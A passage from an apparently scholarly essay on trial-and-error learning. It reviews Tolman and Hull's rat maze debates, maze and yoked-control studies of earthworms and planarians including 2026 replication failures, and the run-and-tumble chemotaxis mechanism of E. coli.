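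This is a good explanation of what Blodgett, Tolman and Honzik found. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and complained that many still say behavioural theories could not explain latent learning. But Hull had to concede much of what Tolman had been arguing, because in his revised theory the size of a reward affected how well a rat performed and no longer how much it learned. Spence went further and proposed that habits of this kind could grow without any reward. In the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, Ritchie (1964), one of the sunburst experimenters, credits Tolman with exposing confusions in the belief that learning requires reward, which is a fairer claim than that he refuted it.

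Hull also had a way to explain anticipation in terms of stimulus and response. When a rat eats, it chews and salivates, and it can make faint versions of these movements with no food present. The sight of the food box comes to trigger them, and with practice so do places earlier and earlier in the maze. The movements produce sensations, and the rat can learn to run in response to those sensations. A rat at the start of the maze can therefore react to food it has not yet reached, through stimuli and responses alone.

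How much this explains depends on how specific the faint movements are. If they amount to a general excitement about food, they can make a rat run faster, but they can't make it skip path 2 and take path 3 after it meets the block in the detour maze. For that, the entrance to path 2 has to evoke faint movements specific to the shared stretch, and that stretch has to have lost its connection with food. A chain like this explains the detour. But a rat that can run through the chain without moving knows what each path leads to, so it has a model, regardless of what Hull called the links.

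The sunburst results were easier for his side to explain. Most of the rats in later experiments chose paths close to the one they had learned, as a theory of trained responses would predict, and the rats in the original experiment may have been walking towards a lamp.

### Hesitating at the junction

Rats often stop at a junction and look each way before moving. Karl Muenzinger named this vicarious trial and error, and Tolman took up the term because he thought the rats might be trying the alternatives in their heads. According to Goodwin (2012), Tolman told the American Psychological Association in 1937 that nearly everything important in psychology could be studied through what a rat does at a choice point in a maze.

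Rats that hesitated more tended to learn better, and they hesitated less as they mastered a task. Dolan and Dayan report that Tolman's contemporaries interpreted this decline as a shift from searching a map to something more automatic. A simpler explanation is that a rat with two nearly equal habits may start towards one side, then the other, until one habit prevails. Practice would then end the hesitation by strengthening the correct habit.

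Brain recordings have since made Tolman's guess more plausible. The hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, an experimenter can estimate which spot the rat's brain is representing at any moment. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish did this with rats that had paused at a choice point. The represented position moved ahead of the rat, down one arm of the maze and then the other. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the hippocampus also abolishes the hesitation, and they call the place-cell activity "consistent with internal exploration of future possibilities".

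Two equally strong habits would not explain why the position represented in the rat's brain moves down the arms of the maze. But a rat can represent an arm without judging how good it is. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish later found that some cells in the ventral striatum that respond to food also become active at choice points, before the rat has any food, so the rat may be evaluating the arms it represents. To show that comparing the arms determines which way the rat turns, an experimenter would have to disrupt the comparison on particular runs and see the choice change.

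### From a map to a decision

In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman distinguished narrow strip maps, which cover one route to a goal, from broad ones that cover the surroundings. A few years later, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl gave Tolman's idea a more exact form, in which the rat learns triplets of a situation, an act and the situation that follows. These triplets are a model, even though they need not include distances or angles. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's article as a break with behaviourism and an early work of cognitive psychology distorts it.

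Latent learning and the detour experiment make a fairly good case that rats learn such triplets. Hull could explain latent learning without them, but his explanation of the detour experiment requires something equivalent. The case for a broad map, on which a rat can find a shortcut it has never taken, was much weaker in 1948 than Tolman thought. Better evidence has come from other animals. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along direct routes that were new to them, though he adds that the bats may have used landmarks nobody noticed.

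Edwin Guthrie, a rival theorist, complained in 1935 that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point. Knowing where each alley leads doesn't make an animal turn. Tolman needed a rule for how the rat uses its map to choose, and several rules would fit his results. The rat might compare the alleys by what lies at the end of each, which would be planning. It might use the map only to recognise where it is, and then do what it usually does there. Or it might approach whatever it associates with food.

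Dolan and Dayan regard mazes as a poor way to separate these possibilities. Experimenters can't easily control everything a rat sees as it moves around, and the rat may navigate using specialised abilities that it doesn't use for other decisions. An animal may also approach a signal for food without knowing that its movement brings the food closer. Later experimenters therefore moved to levers, where they could use outcome devaluation and the rat didn't have to navigate.

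## Worms in mazes, from Yerkes's earthworm to the failed replications of 2026

Tolman and Hull disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze, but both accepted that it learns something. For worms, the question is whether they learn anything at all. An earthworm's nervous system is a chain of nearly identical nerve clusters, and a flatworm's brain has about 10,000 to 12,000 neurons. If such simple animals change their behaviour because of what followed their own choices, trial-and-error learning does not need a complex nervous system. Experimenters have tested worms in mazes since 1912 and have repeatedly found that a worm's performance can improve without any learning.

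### The earthworm called No. 2

In *Habit and its relations to the nervous system in the earthworm*, Robert Yerkes asked whether an earthworm can acquire a habit, how long the habit lasts and whether it depends on the brain. He built a T-maze from plate glass. A correct turn led the worm to a dark, moist tube, and a wrong one led it to sandpaper and then to strong salt water or an electric shock. In *Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis*, Wilson, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) note that Yerkes mentioned collecting many worms but devoted his 1912 paper to one, No. 2. That worm improved over many days, but they find the evidence far from compelling.

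In his 1966 review *Comparative Physiology*, James McConnell adds that Yerkes cut off the worm's first five segments, including its brain, and that the worm still turned the correct way. As a new brain grew, the worm gradually forgot the maze. According to McConnell, nobody had tried to repeat this.

Yerkes knew that the worm might be following its own mucus, but thought a trail could not explain its occasional perfect series of runs. Later work made the trail a better explanation than he had thought. Ressler, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Alarm pheromone in the earthworm Lumbricus terrestris*, found that a hurt earthworm secretes mucus that repels both other worms and the same worm when it comes back. Left undisturbed, the mucus stays repellent for at least several months.

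Suppose a worm follows a fixed rule of turning away from the smell of alarm mucus. On its first run it happens to turn left, gets a shock and leaves alarm mucus in the left arm. On the next run it smells the mucus and turns right. Its errors fall, as a learner's would, but only because it has changed the maze, and the only record of the bad turn is the mucus on the glass. The fixed-rule animal that followed the smell of food never improved, because its maze stayed the same.

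Rosenkoetter and Boice (1975), in *Earthworm pheromones and T-maze performance*, tested the idea on 60 earthworms of two species. The worms appeared to learn to turn left or right only when the maze contained fluid that worms had released from their body cavities on earlier trials. The fluid attracted one species and repelled the other, and ordinary mucus seemed to have no effect on either. This is hard to reconcile with the alarm mucus, because the body fluid attracted *Lumbricus terrestris*, the species Ressler's group used. Whatever the chemical is, the worms' improvement depended on it, and Wilson and colleagues write that interest in this kind of learning in earthworms then waned.

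### An earthworm that can turn off a lamp

Wilson and colleagues put each worm on a wet Duplo board instead of in a maze, and it crawled among the plastic pegs. In each trial, a small motor shook the board for 30 seconds, and then a bright lamp came on unless the worm had passed three pegs during the shaking. Once lit, the lamp went off as soon as the worm passed three pegs in the light, or after 30 seconds if it did not.

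Eighteen worms had 12 trials each. Each was paired with a yoked control, which received the same lights for the same lengths of time but could not affect them. The worms that could control the lights passed three pegs more often than their partners, both under the lamp and during the shaking. Chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in 20.

The shaking result may be classical conditioning, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. For the worms that had control, shaking came just before light, whereas their partners received the two separately. A worm that has learned that shaking predicts light might respond to shaking by moving as it does under the light, without having learned what moving achieves.

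The result for the light has another weakness. If they scored it as they describe, the worm in control would score higher than its partner even if neither learned anything. Suppose each worm has an even chance of passing three pegs within 30 seconds. The worm in control scores on 50 per cent of its lights, because the lamp stays on until it succeeds or the time runs out. But whenever it succeeds early, its partner's light also ends early, so the partner has less time and scores on only about 38 per cent. The change over the session is better evidence of learning, because a scoring bias should be present from the first trial. In 13 of the 18 pairs, the worm in control had a larger share of its responses to the light in the second half of the session than its partner did.

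### Flatworms that learn and then refuse

The flatworms in these experiments are planarians, small freshwater animals that usually avoid light. In 1962 Jay Boyd Best and I. Rubinstein tested them in a plastic maze with one lit arm and one dark arm. They drained the water, which a planarian needs, and flooded the maze again when the worm chose correctly. Some worms had to choose the lit arm and others the dark one, and the two arms changed sides at random.

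The worms had no preference at first. By the second session they favoured whichever arm brought back the water, and some kept improving into the third or fourth session. After its best session, each worm did significantly worse than chance. A session or two later it refused to run at all, though it moved normally in its home bowl just before and after.

Donald Jensen, a critic of the worm experiments, argued that light can make a planarian turn towards or away from it, depending on other conditions. McConnell replied persuasively that some worms had learned to approach the light and others the dark, so the "other conditions" were what most people call learning. The correct arm also changed sides, which makes a chemical trail an unlikely explanation, because a trail in the left arm doesn't help a worm when the correct arm may next be on the right.

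The reversal is odd, but it doesn't count against learning, because a worm that chooses the wrong arm more often than chance can still tell the arms apart. Best suspected that the worms disliked the cramped wells of the maze. Hungry worms would not eat there unless they could come and go freely, and a larger chamber between trials reduced both the reversal and the refusals. If confinement follows every run, a correct choice brings something bad along with the water. That could explain why the worms stopped running, though it explains less well why they first preferred the wrong arm.

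### How a yoked control works

In 1963, Lee instead put a single planarian in a round well about two centimetres across, under a bright lamp. A beam of light about a millimetre wide passed up through the floor to a detector. When the worm crossed the beam, the lamp went off for 15 minutes.

This worm might cross the beam more often without having learned anything, because the light or the repeated changes from light to dark agitate it. Lee therefore put a second, "yoked" worm in an identical well beside it, under the same lamp. When the first worm crossed its beam, the lamp went off for both, but the yoked worm's crossings of its own beam had no effect. Both worms had the same light and darkness at the same moments, and only the first worm caused the changes.

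Best repeated the experiment with 14 pairs, which he ran continuously for 42.5 to 191 hours. He calculated the percentage of half-hour periods in which a worm crossed its beam once or twice.

| | First nine hours | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Worms that controlled the lamp | 22.8% | 30.9% |
| Yoked worms | 22.8% | 15.1% |

The measure is strange, since a half-hour with three crossings apparently doesn't count, but Best reports that the total numbers of crossings showed the same pattern. About half of the final gap comes from the yoked worms, which crossed less as time went on. Best suggested that they might have learned that moving did no good. They may also have tired, in which case the lamp's effect was to keep their partners moving. There are few data towards the end, with only three pairs left after 120 hours.

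Jensen and E. S. Halas proposed an explanation that doesn't involve learning. Planarians tend to move in the light and rest in the dark. A worm that turns the lamp off is at the beam when it does so, and comes to rest nearby, while its yoked partner could be anywhere in its own well. When the light comes back, the worm near the beam is more likely to cross it again. The yoked control gives both worms the same light but doesn't control where each worm is when the light changes.

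Best answered that planarians do not stop so promptly. After the lamp went off, a worm might circle the well half a dozen times or more, and both worms crossed their beams in the dark as well as in the light. His strongest argument was that resting near the beam should have produced extra crossings from the start, but the two groups were level for the first nine hours.

Best answered another objection the same way. The detector cast a shadow, and worms might head for it. The worm that controlled the lamp would cross the beam on its way, turning off the light in both wells before its partner had reached the shadow in its own well. Best showed that this can happen by painting a black spot under the detector, whitening the rest of the well and turning up the light. Untrained worms that controlled the lamp then crossed more often than their partners, but they did not do so in the ordinary wells.

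His answers are reasonable, but the equal start doesn't settle the matter. A worm that has been under a lamp for two days may circle less after dark than a fresh one, and it would then begin to rest near the beam. Another researcher, Seydoux, said at a conference that the two groups differed in her apparatus as soon as she put untrained worms in. McConnell notes that she gave no detailed report.

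Best next gave another species two seven-hour sessions, 41 hours apart. In the first, the worms in control and their partners crossed equally often. In the second, the worms in control crossed more from the start, as if they had learned during the break. These results cover only 64 pairs, because Best excluded 68 others whose second session fell within two days of a half-moon. He believed the effect did not appear at those times.

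The worms lived indoors and could not see the moon. Best proposed that they might be responding to changes in cosmic rays, or keeping time together as a colony. He had some reason to look for a cycle, because earlier maze results had seemed to follow one of about a month, though the new cycle was about half as long. Anyone who sorts noisy results by date and tries more than one length of cycle has a good chance of finding a group of dates on which the effect looks strong. This doesn't undermine the 14 pairs in the earlier experiment, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

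### Punishing a worm's favourite turn

A recent T-maze experiment has larger effects and simpler measurements. In *Can Theta Burst Electromagnetic Fields Disrupt Learning in Planaria?*, Ghassemkhani and Dotta (2025) gave each planarian ten runs and kept only those that chose the same arm at least seven times. Each remaining worm had ten more runs a day for the next three days. In the punished group, a lamp above the maze came on for a minute whenever a worm entered the arm it had preferred. Another group had the same runs without the lamp. The table gives the average number of times, out of ten, that the worms chose the arm they had first preferred.

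| | Selection day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished (31 worms) | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Unpunished (32 worms) | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The punished worms would have chosen their preferred arm somewhat less often even without punishment. A worm that is equally likely to turn either way still has a 34 per cent chance of choosing the same arm at least seven times in ten. Worms that pass the test by chance average 7.4 choices of that arm on the day of the test and 5 on the next, so they seem to lose a preference although they had none. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme score is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

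There is good reason to expect it in planarians. In *The conditioning and memory retention of planaria (Dugesia tigrina) for directional preferences*, Abbott and Wong (2008) found that many worms seemed to favour one direction in a single set of ten runs, but most showed no bias over several sets.

The unpunished worms passed the same selection test as the punished worms, so the drop in their scores gives a rough measure of the effect of regression to the mean. Their scores fell by 1.2 choices, while the punished worms' scores fell by 4.8. Regression also acts mainly between the selection day and day 1, so it does not explain why the punished worms' scores then fell from 5.7 to 3.6.

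The lamp could still have changed the worms' behaviour without teaching them which arm to avoid. Punished worms spent many minutes under a bright light, while the others spent none, and repeated exposure might disturb a worm enough to make its turns random. To rule this out, the experiment needed yoked worms that received the light whenever a punished partner did, whichever arm they had chosen. If light alone upsets a preference, the yoked worms would have lost theirs too.

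Random turning would bring the average down to 5. The punished worms' average fell below that, which is the best evidence in the study that they were avoiding a particular arm. But Ghassemkhani and Dotta punished two other groups in the same way and also exposed them once to a weak magnetic field, one group before the first day of punishment and the other just after that day's runs. These groups ended at 5.8 and 5.9, and the researchers conclude that the field disrupts learning. If the field did nothing, the three punished groups can be combined, and their average on day 3 was 5.0, the same as random turning would give.

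Chemical traces are another possibility, since Ghassemkhani and Dotta do not describe cleaning the maze between runs. Planarians leave slime wherever they crawl, and McConnell's laboratory found that they strongly prefer slimed surfaces, so ordinary slime should have drawn the worms back to the punished arm. A substance they release in distress might have kept them away, as in earthworms, but nobody has shown that a minute of light makes a planarian release one.

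McConnell reported that planarians in a freshly cleaned apparatus wave their heads and keep changing direction. He noted that most successful experiments had used slimed mazes, while many failures had used clean ones, and took this to mean that cleaning prevents learning. But the same pattern would appear if the worms in slimed mazes had followed slime trails instead of learning. A better solution is to coat the whole maze evenly with slime, so that the worm is comfortable but has no trail to follow.

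Qian, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial localization ability of planarians identified through a light maze paradigm*, used new mazes instead. Over several days their planarians searched a lit square pool for a dark chamber. On the fourth day each worm had a newly printed pool, and the worms still found the chamber sooner than on the first day, so they were not relying on old trails. But from the second day on, Qian and colleagues left out about a third of the worms because they rested too long. A worm that failed to find the chamber scored the full 40 minutes, so leaving these worms out lowered the later averages and made the improvement look larger. The study also had no untrained group and no test with the chamber in a new place.

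Abbott and Wong shocked planarians for choosing a particular arm of a Y-maze. The worms' preferences shifted during the three days of shocks, but once the shocks stopped, the worms returned to their original bias and matched worms that had never been shocked. Abbott and Wong suggest that 30 training runs may be too few for a lasting memory. In the 1960s, Allan Jacobson had trained planarians until they chose their less favoured side nine times in ten, but that habit was also unstable.

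### The replications of 2026

By the end of the 1970s most psychologists had stopped studying planarians, partly because of the controversy over McConnell's claims that one worm could acquire another's memories by eating it. Those claims rested on classical conditioning, in which light comes just before a shock and the worm learns to contract at the light. An earlier review counted 36 successes with this method and seven published failures.

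In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) repeated Jacobson's 1967 procedure, which had the best controls. Twelve planarians received 125 pairings of light and shock, in blocks of 25. Another twelve received the lights and shocks separately, in random order. The number of contractions at the light had risen by 1.40 per block in Jacobson's experiment, but changed by −0.02 per block in the new one. The size of the difference is uncertain because Jacobson's figure comes from five published averages, but the new worms clearly did not improve.

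Kelso and colleagues also tried a newer procedure adapted from work on rodents, ultraviolet light in place of the light or the shock, a second species, and worms from a river in Ann Arbor, where McConnell probably collected his. None of these changes produced learning, and a computer program that measured the worms' body shapes found no sign of it either. McConnell's explanation for earlier failures, that the troughs lacked slime, doesn't apply here, because Kelso and colleagues let other planarians slime the trough before each day's training.

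To check how well people could recognise the response, two observers scored the same trials. They agreed on 92 per cent of them, but on nearly all of those trials both had seen nothing. When at least one observer reported a contraction, the other agreed only 22 per cent of the time. In another set of recordings, two observers agreed on 87 per cent of trials about whether a worm contracted to the shock, so a real contraction is not hard to see. If the responses to light in the old experiments were as faint as these, an observer who expected learning could easily have found it.

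Planarians may still be capable of classical conditioning. In *Conditioned place avoidance in the planaria Schmidtea mediterranea* (2023), Jordan, Alcalá and colleagues shocked planarians on a rough surface and then used automatic tracking to see where the worms spent their time. After 10-volt shocks, the worms avoided the rough side more than unshocked worms did, but the difference was gone by the next day's test. After 5-volt shocks, the difference was not significant. The shocks came whatever the worm did, so this too is learning about a signal, in this case a place.

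Kelso and colleagues did not test mazes or Lee's wells, and they state explicitly that their failure does not support any general conclusion about whether planarians can learn. Their findings about observers also matter less for those experiments, because it is much easier to see which arm a worm has entered than whether it has twitched, and in Lee's wells a detector did the counting. But the maze studies come from the same period, and often the same laboratories, as the conditioning studies that nobody can now reproduce, and they need repeating at least as much.

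### What the worms may have learned

Planarians can probably learn from the results of their actions, but no single experiment proves it. Best and Rubinstein's maze gives the strongest evidence, because the worms came to prefer light or dark depending on which brought water, and they could not have done this by following a trail. Best also replicated Lee's effect in a second laboratory. The evidence for earthworms is weaker, because Rosenkoetter and Boice explained the maze results without learning, and the 2014 yoked experiment found small differences that could have other causes.

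None of these experiments tests for planning. In each, the same kind of choice kept leading to the same result, so a stored tendency to approach the light, turn right or keep moving could explain everything the experimenters saw. Best thought the worms in his wells might have learned only that "one fares better if one moves", and he did not claim they knew that crossing the beam turned off the lamp. Planarians hesitating in the maze reminded him of Tolman's rats at a junction, but two nearly equal tendencies would also make a worm hesitate.

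A test for planning would have to resemble the one with the spoiled cheese. An experimenter could teach a planarian that the lit arm of a maze leads to one food and the dark arm to another, then make one of the foods repellent in the worm's home bowl. The worm would then be tested in a fresh maze with no trace of that food. If it avoided the arm that had led to the food on its first run, it would be using what it learned at home to avoid an arm where nothing bad had happened to it.

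## Bacteria that run and tumble, from 1972

Unlike a planarian, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no brain. It is a single cell about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, yet it finds its way to food. Biologists have known since the 1880s that bacteria gather around certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis, but until 1972 they did not know how such a small cell finds the right direction.

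A cell might compare the concentration of food at its two ends. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated how precise that comparison would have to be. In one gradient that bacteria climb readily, the concentration falls by about two-thirds over 20 millimetres, so the two ends of a cell differ by only one part in 10,000. Bacteria can also follow an attractant (a chemical that draws them) so dilute that a small sample of water at each end would hold about 60 molecules. The molecules' random movement would change that number by about eight from moment to moment, which would hide a difference of one part in 10,000.

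Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, adds that a swimming cell meets more molecules in front than behind whichever way it goes. If it compared the concentrations at its two ends, every direction would seem to lead towards food. The difficulty comes from the cell's speed as well as its size. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that bacteria crawling slowly over a surface can compare concentrations along their bodies.

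### Following one cell

Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that automatically followed a single swimming *E. coli* in three dimensions. They found that the cell alternates between fairly straight runs and brief tumbles, when it turns without moving forward. Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces one of their tracks, which shows a cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres a second. A mutant that could swim but not follow chemicals made a single run lasting all 7.2 seconds of its track.

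The cell swims by turning several long filaments, called flagella, each with its own motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. Runs last about a second on average. According to Saragosti, Silberzan and Buguin (2012), in *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis*, Berg and Brown found that tumbles lasted 0.14 seconds on average and changed the cell's direction by an average of 69 degrees. A completely random change would average 90 degrees, so the cell keeps a little of its old heading.

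The duration of each run is random too. In steady conditions, a run that has just begun is as likely to end in the next instant as one that has already lasted three seconds. Runs last one second on average, so about one in 20 lasts longer than three.

In a gradient of attractant, runs that happened to carry a cell towards higher concentrations lasted longer than usual. Runs towards lower concentrations were no shorter than usual, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist". The cell sets off in a more or less random direction and keeps going for longer if that direction turns out to be good, but it never steers towards food.

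### Changing the water all at once

A cell could make longer runs up a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, or by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Macnab and Koshland distinguished between the two possibilities using *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*.

Macnab and Koshland pumped bacteria in plain liquid through a small tube, where the liquid mixed with a solution of serine, an amino acid that attracts them. In about a fifth of a second, the serine concentration around the cells rose from zero to 0.76 millimoles per litre. Macnab and Koshland began watching half a second after they stopped the flow. By then the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared the serine at its two ends would find no difference and swim normally.

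Instead, the cells swam unusually smoothly, whichever way they were heading, and took up to five minutes to return to normal. When the mixing lowered the serine from 1 to 0.24 millimoles per litre, the cells tumbled repeatedly and recovered after about 12 seconds.

Mixing without a change in serine had no effect, so the turbulence was not responsible. The amount of serine was not responsible either, since cells swam at 27 to 29 micrometres a second in steady concentrations from zero to 1 millimole per litre. In a blind test of 15 cases, two observers each judged correctly every time whether the serine had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Someone guessing at random among the three would get all 15 right about once in 14 million attempts.

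These changes were far more abrupt than any a swimming cell normally meets. In 1974 Brown and Berg made the change gradual by using an enzyme to produce an attractant throughout the liquid. Runs became longer, whichever way the cell was swimming. When they used the enzyme to remove the attractant gradually, the runs did not change.

Berg attributes the difference to a threshold below which cells ignore worsening conditions. A sudden large drop exceeds this threshold, which would account for the tumbling that Macnab and Koshland saw. But *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011) cites newer experiments in which cells responded in proportion to weak signals, without a threshold. It is therefore less certain how much a gentle decline shortens runs than how much a gentle improvement lengthens them.

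### From receptor to motor

Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, describe the proteins that carry out the comparison. The process begins at receptors that cross the cell's inner membrane. The outer part of a receptor can bind an attractant, and the inner part holds an enzyme called CheA. While CheA is active, it attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a smaller protein, CheY. CheY drifts to the motors and, if it carries phosphate, makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble.

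When an attractant binds to a receptor, it makes CheA less active. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the tumble signal soon weakens. The motors go on turning counterclockwise and the run continues. The motors respond about 0.2 seconds after the concentration changes.

With these proteins alone, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and could not detect whether conditions were still improving. Two slower enzymes restore normal tumbling. CheR adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and each tag makes CheA more active. CheB removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is active. When an attractant reduces CheA's activity, CheB slows down while CheR continues, so tags build up until CheA is as active as before.

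The methyl tags serve as a memory because they change slowly. According to Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, CheY changes in less than a second, while methylation changes over seconds to minutes. The attractant on the receptors therefore reflects the present concentration, while the tags still reflect an earlier one. CheA's activity depends on both, so it depends on whether the concentration has changed.

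The system is very sensitive. Berg calculates that one extra aspartate molecule bound to a cell with 600 aspartate receptors briefly raises the fraction of time a motor turns counterclockwise by about 0.1.

### A comparison over four seconds

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back in time the bacteria compare concentrations. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell and they could see which way it was spinning. They then released puffs of attractant as short as 0.02 seconds from a fine pipette and averaged the responses to many puffs.

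The chance of counterclockwise turning rose quickly, peaked about 0.4 seconds after the puff and was back to normal after one second. It then fell below normal for about three seconds. The rise and the dip had equal areas. Engineers call this kind of curve an impulse response. For small stimuli, it predicts the response to any other pattern, because any pattern is a series of puffs. A puff within the past second makes a tumble less likely, and a puff one to four seconds ago makes it more likely.

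A rough version weights the past second by 3 and each of the three seconds before it by minus 1. The table shows these weights applied to four invented histories.

| Concentration in each of the last four seconds, oldest first | Past second × 3 | Sum of the three before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 39 | 33 | +6 |
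| 13, 12, 11, 10 | 30 | 36 | −6 |

The cell lengthens its run when the difference is positive. It responds the same way to any steady concentration, whether high or low, because the weights add up to zero.

Experiments with mutants confirm that methylation supplies the negative part. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that cells without working CheR and CheB gave the past second about the usual weight but did not compare it with anything earlier. They did not adapt to a small step in concentration over periods of up to 12 seconds. Cells without working CheZ had a memory of at least 40 seconds.

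With a four-second memory, a cell swimming at 20 micrometres a second compares places about 40 micrometres apart. In the 20-millimetre gradient, this raises the difference from one part in 10,000 to about one in 500, which makes the comparison much easier. A longer memory would increase the difference further, but collisions with water molecules can turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so old readings would be a poor guide to its present direction.

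In *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006) simulated this trade-off. With the best averaging time, cells climbed an average of 249 micrometres in 80 seconds. With half that averaging time, they climbed 169 micrometres because they averaged out less of the noise. With four times the best averaging time, they climbed 213 micrometres. The best averaging time depended on the gradient and the background concentration.

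### Why adaptation is exact

After a lasting change in attractant, the cell's tumbling returns almost exactly to its earlier rate. This would be surprising if it required an exact amount of each protein, since those amounts vary between cells. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a simpler explanation in 1997. According to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004), its main assumption is that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors.

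Let *M* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *A* the fraction of receptors that are active. CheR adds groups at a steady rate *R*. CheB removes them at a rate *B* × *A*, where *B* depends on how much CheB the cell has. Then

rate of change of *M* = *R* − *B* × *A*.

*M* stops changing only when *A* = *R*/*B*, a value that does not depend on the amount of attractant. For example, if *R* is 1 and *B* is 4, the resting activity is 0.25. Suppose a dose of attractant lowers the activity to 0.10. CheB now removes methyl groups at a rate of 0.4 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so *M* grows. The extra groups raise the activity until it reaches 0.25 again. After a larger dose, *M* must grow more to bring the activity back to that level.

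If CheB removed methyl groups from active and inactive receptors alike, *M* would not respond to changes in activity, and the activity would not return to its resting level. Andrews and colleagues call the actual mechanism integral feedback, because *M* adds up the past differences between the activity and its resting level.

The model predicts that changing the amount of CheR alters how fast a cell adapts and its resting tumbling rate, but not how precisely it returns to that rate. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by making cells produce very different amounts of CheR, and their results matched the prediction.

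### How fast a cell climbs

The effect of longer runs is easiest to calculate in one dimension. Suppose a cell can swim only up or down a gradient at speed *v*, and is equally likely to go either way after each tumble. If its runs last *t*<sub>up</sub> on average in one direction and *t*<sub>down</sub> in the other, then, ignoring the time it spends tumbling,

drift = *v* (*t*<sub>up</sub> − *t*<sub>down</sub>) / (*t*<sub>up</sub> + *t*<sub>down</sub>).

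The cell swims at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs average 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 1.0 second down, so it gains 24 micrometres on an average run up and loses 20 on an average run down. Its net gain is 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds, or about 1.8 micrometres a second. At that rate, it would take about nine minutes to climb one millimetre, a distance it could swim directly in 50 seconds.

Berg reports a similar drift of 1.7 micrometres a second from a three-dimensional simulation of 100 cells, each followed for ten minutes. Saragosti and colleagues measured 5.1 micrometres a second in a gradient of glucose. They calculate that longer runs alone could not produce a drift this fast, and attribute more than 30 per cent of it to shorter tumbles after runs up the gradient, which leave the cell closer to its old heading. Chatterjee and colleagues cite experiments that suggest tumbles do not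 change in this way, so the size of this contribution is unsettled.

In 2021 Henry Mattingly and colleagues combined measurements of swimming with measurements of signalling inside single cells to work out how much information a cell uses. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether the cell is swimming up or down the gradient. Mattingly's team found that a cell has much less than one bit when it tumbles or keeps swimming, yet it climbs the gradient at more than half the maximum speed that its information would allow.

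In a 2024 preprint, the same group calculated that a perfect sensor that registered every arriving molecule would gather about 100 times as much information as *E. coli* does. The random arrival of molecules, which Berg had treated as a limit on the cell's precision, is therefore not the main limit in those conditions. The cell can manage with such poor information because a run in the wrong direction lasts only about a second, and the cell can then try again immediately.

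### Searching without learning

Like Jennings's *Oxytricha*, *E. coli* searches by trial and error but shows no sign of learning from it. After every tumble the cell has a slight tendency to keep its previous heading, and a good run does not strengthen that tendency. Nothing in the mechanism would make a cell climb the same gradient better an hour later.

The methyl groups resemble the stored values in the T-maze. They record what the cell has recently met, CheA's activity reflects how far present conditions differ from that record, and the difference corrects the record, much as a prediction error corrects a value. But unlike those values, which each belonged to a particular turn, the methyl groups hold no information about which movement was good, and new readings replace the old ones within seconds. *E. coli* therefore follows a fixed rule with a short memory. Calling that learning would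 raise the question of whether language models also learn during a conversation, when their weights stay fixed.

Brown and Berg's enzyme experiment supports this reading. The attractant increased everywhere at once, and the cells, like the yoked worms in the planarian experiments, had done nothing to cause the change. They still lengthened their runs, as if their own swimming had brought the improvement. A rule that compares now with a moment ago can produce this behavior without any information about the cause.

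An experimenter could test for learning by rewarding a movement that the reward normally suppresses. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, suggest asking whether the consequences of a movement can change some property of it, such as its speed. The experimenter could give a cell fixed in place a puff of aspartate whenever its motor turned clockwise. If the cell learned, it would turn clockwise more often as training went on. Under the known mechanism, each puff should briefly favour counterclockwise turning, and the hundredth should have the same effect as the first.

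Lei and colleagues note that models with only one or two internal variables reproduce the varied responses seen in experiments on *E. coli*. Little of this behavior therefore needs to be explained by learning, although most of these experiments last minutes and were not designed to find lasting changes.

### What a lineage can learn

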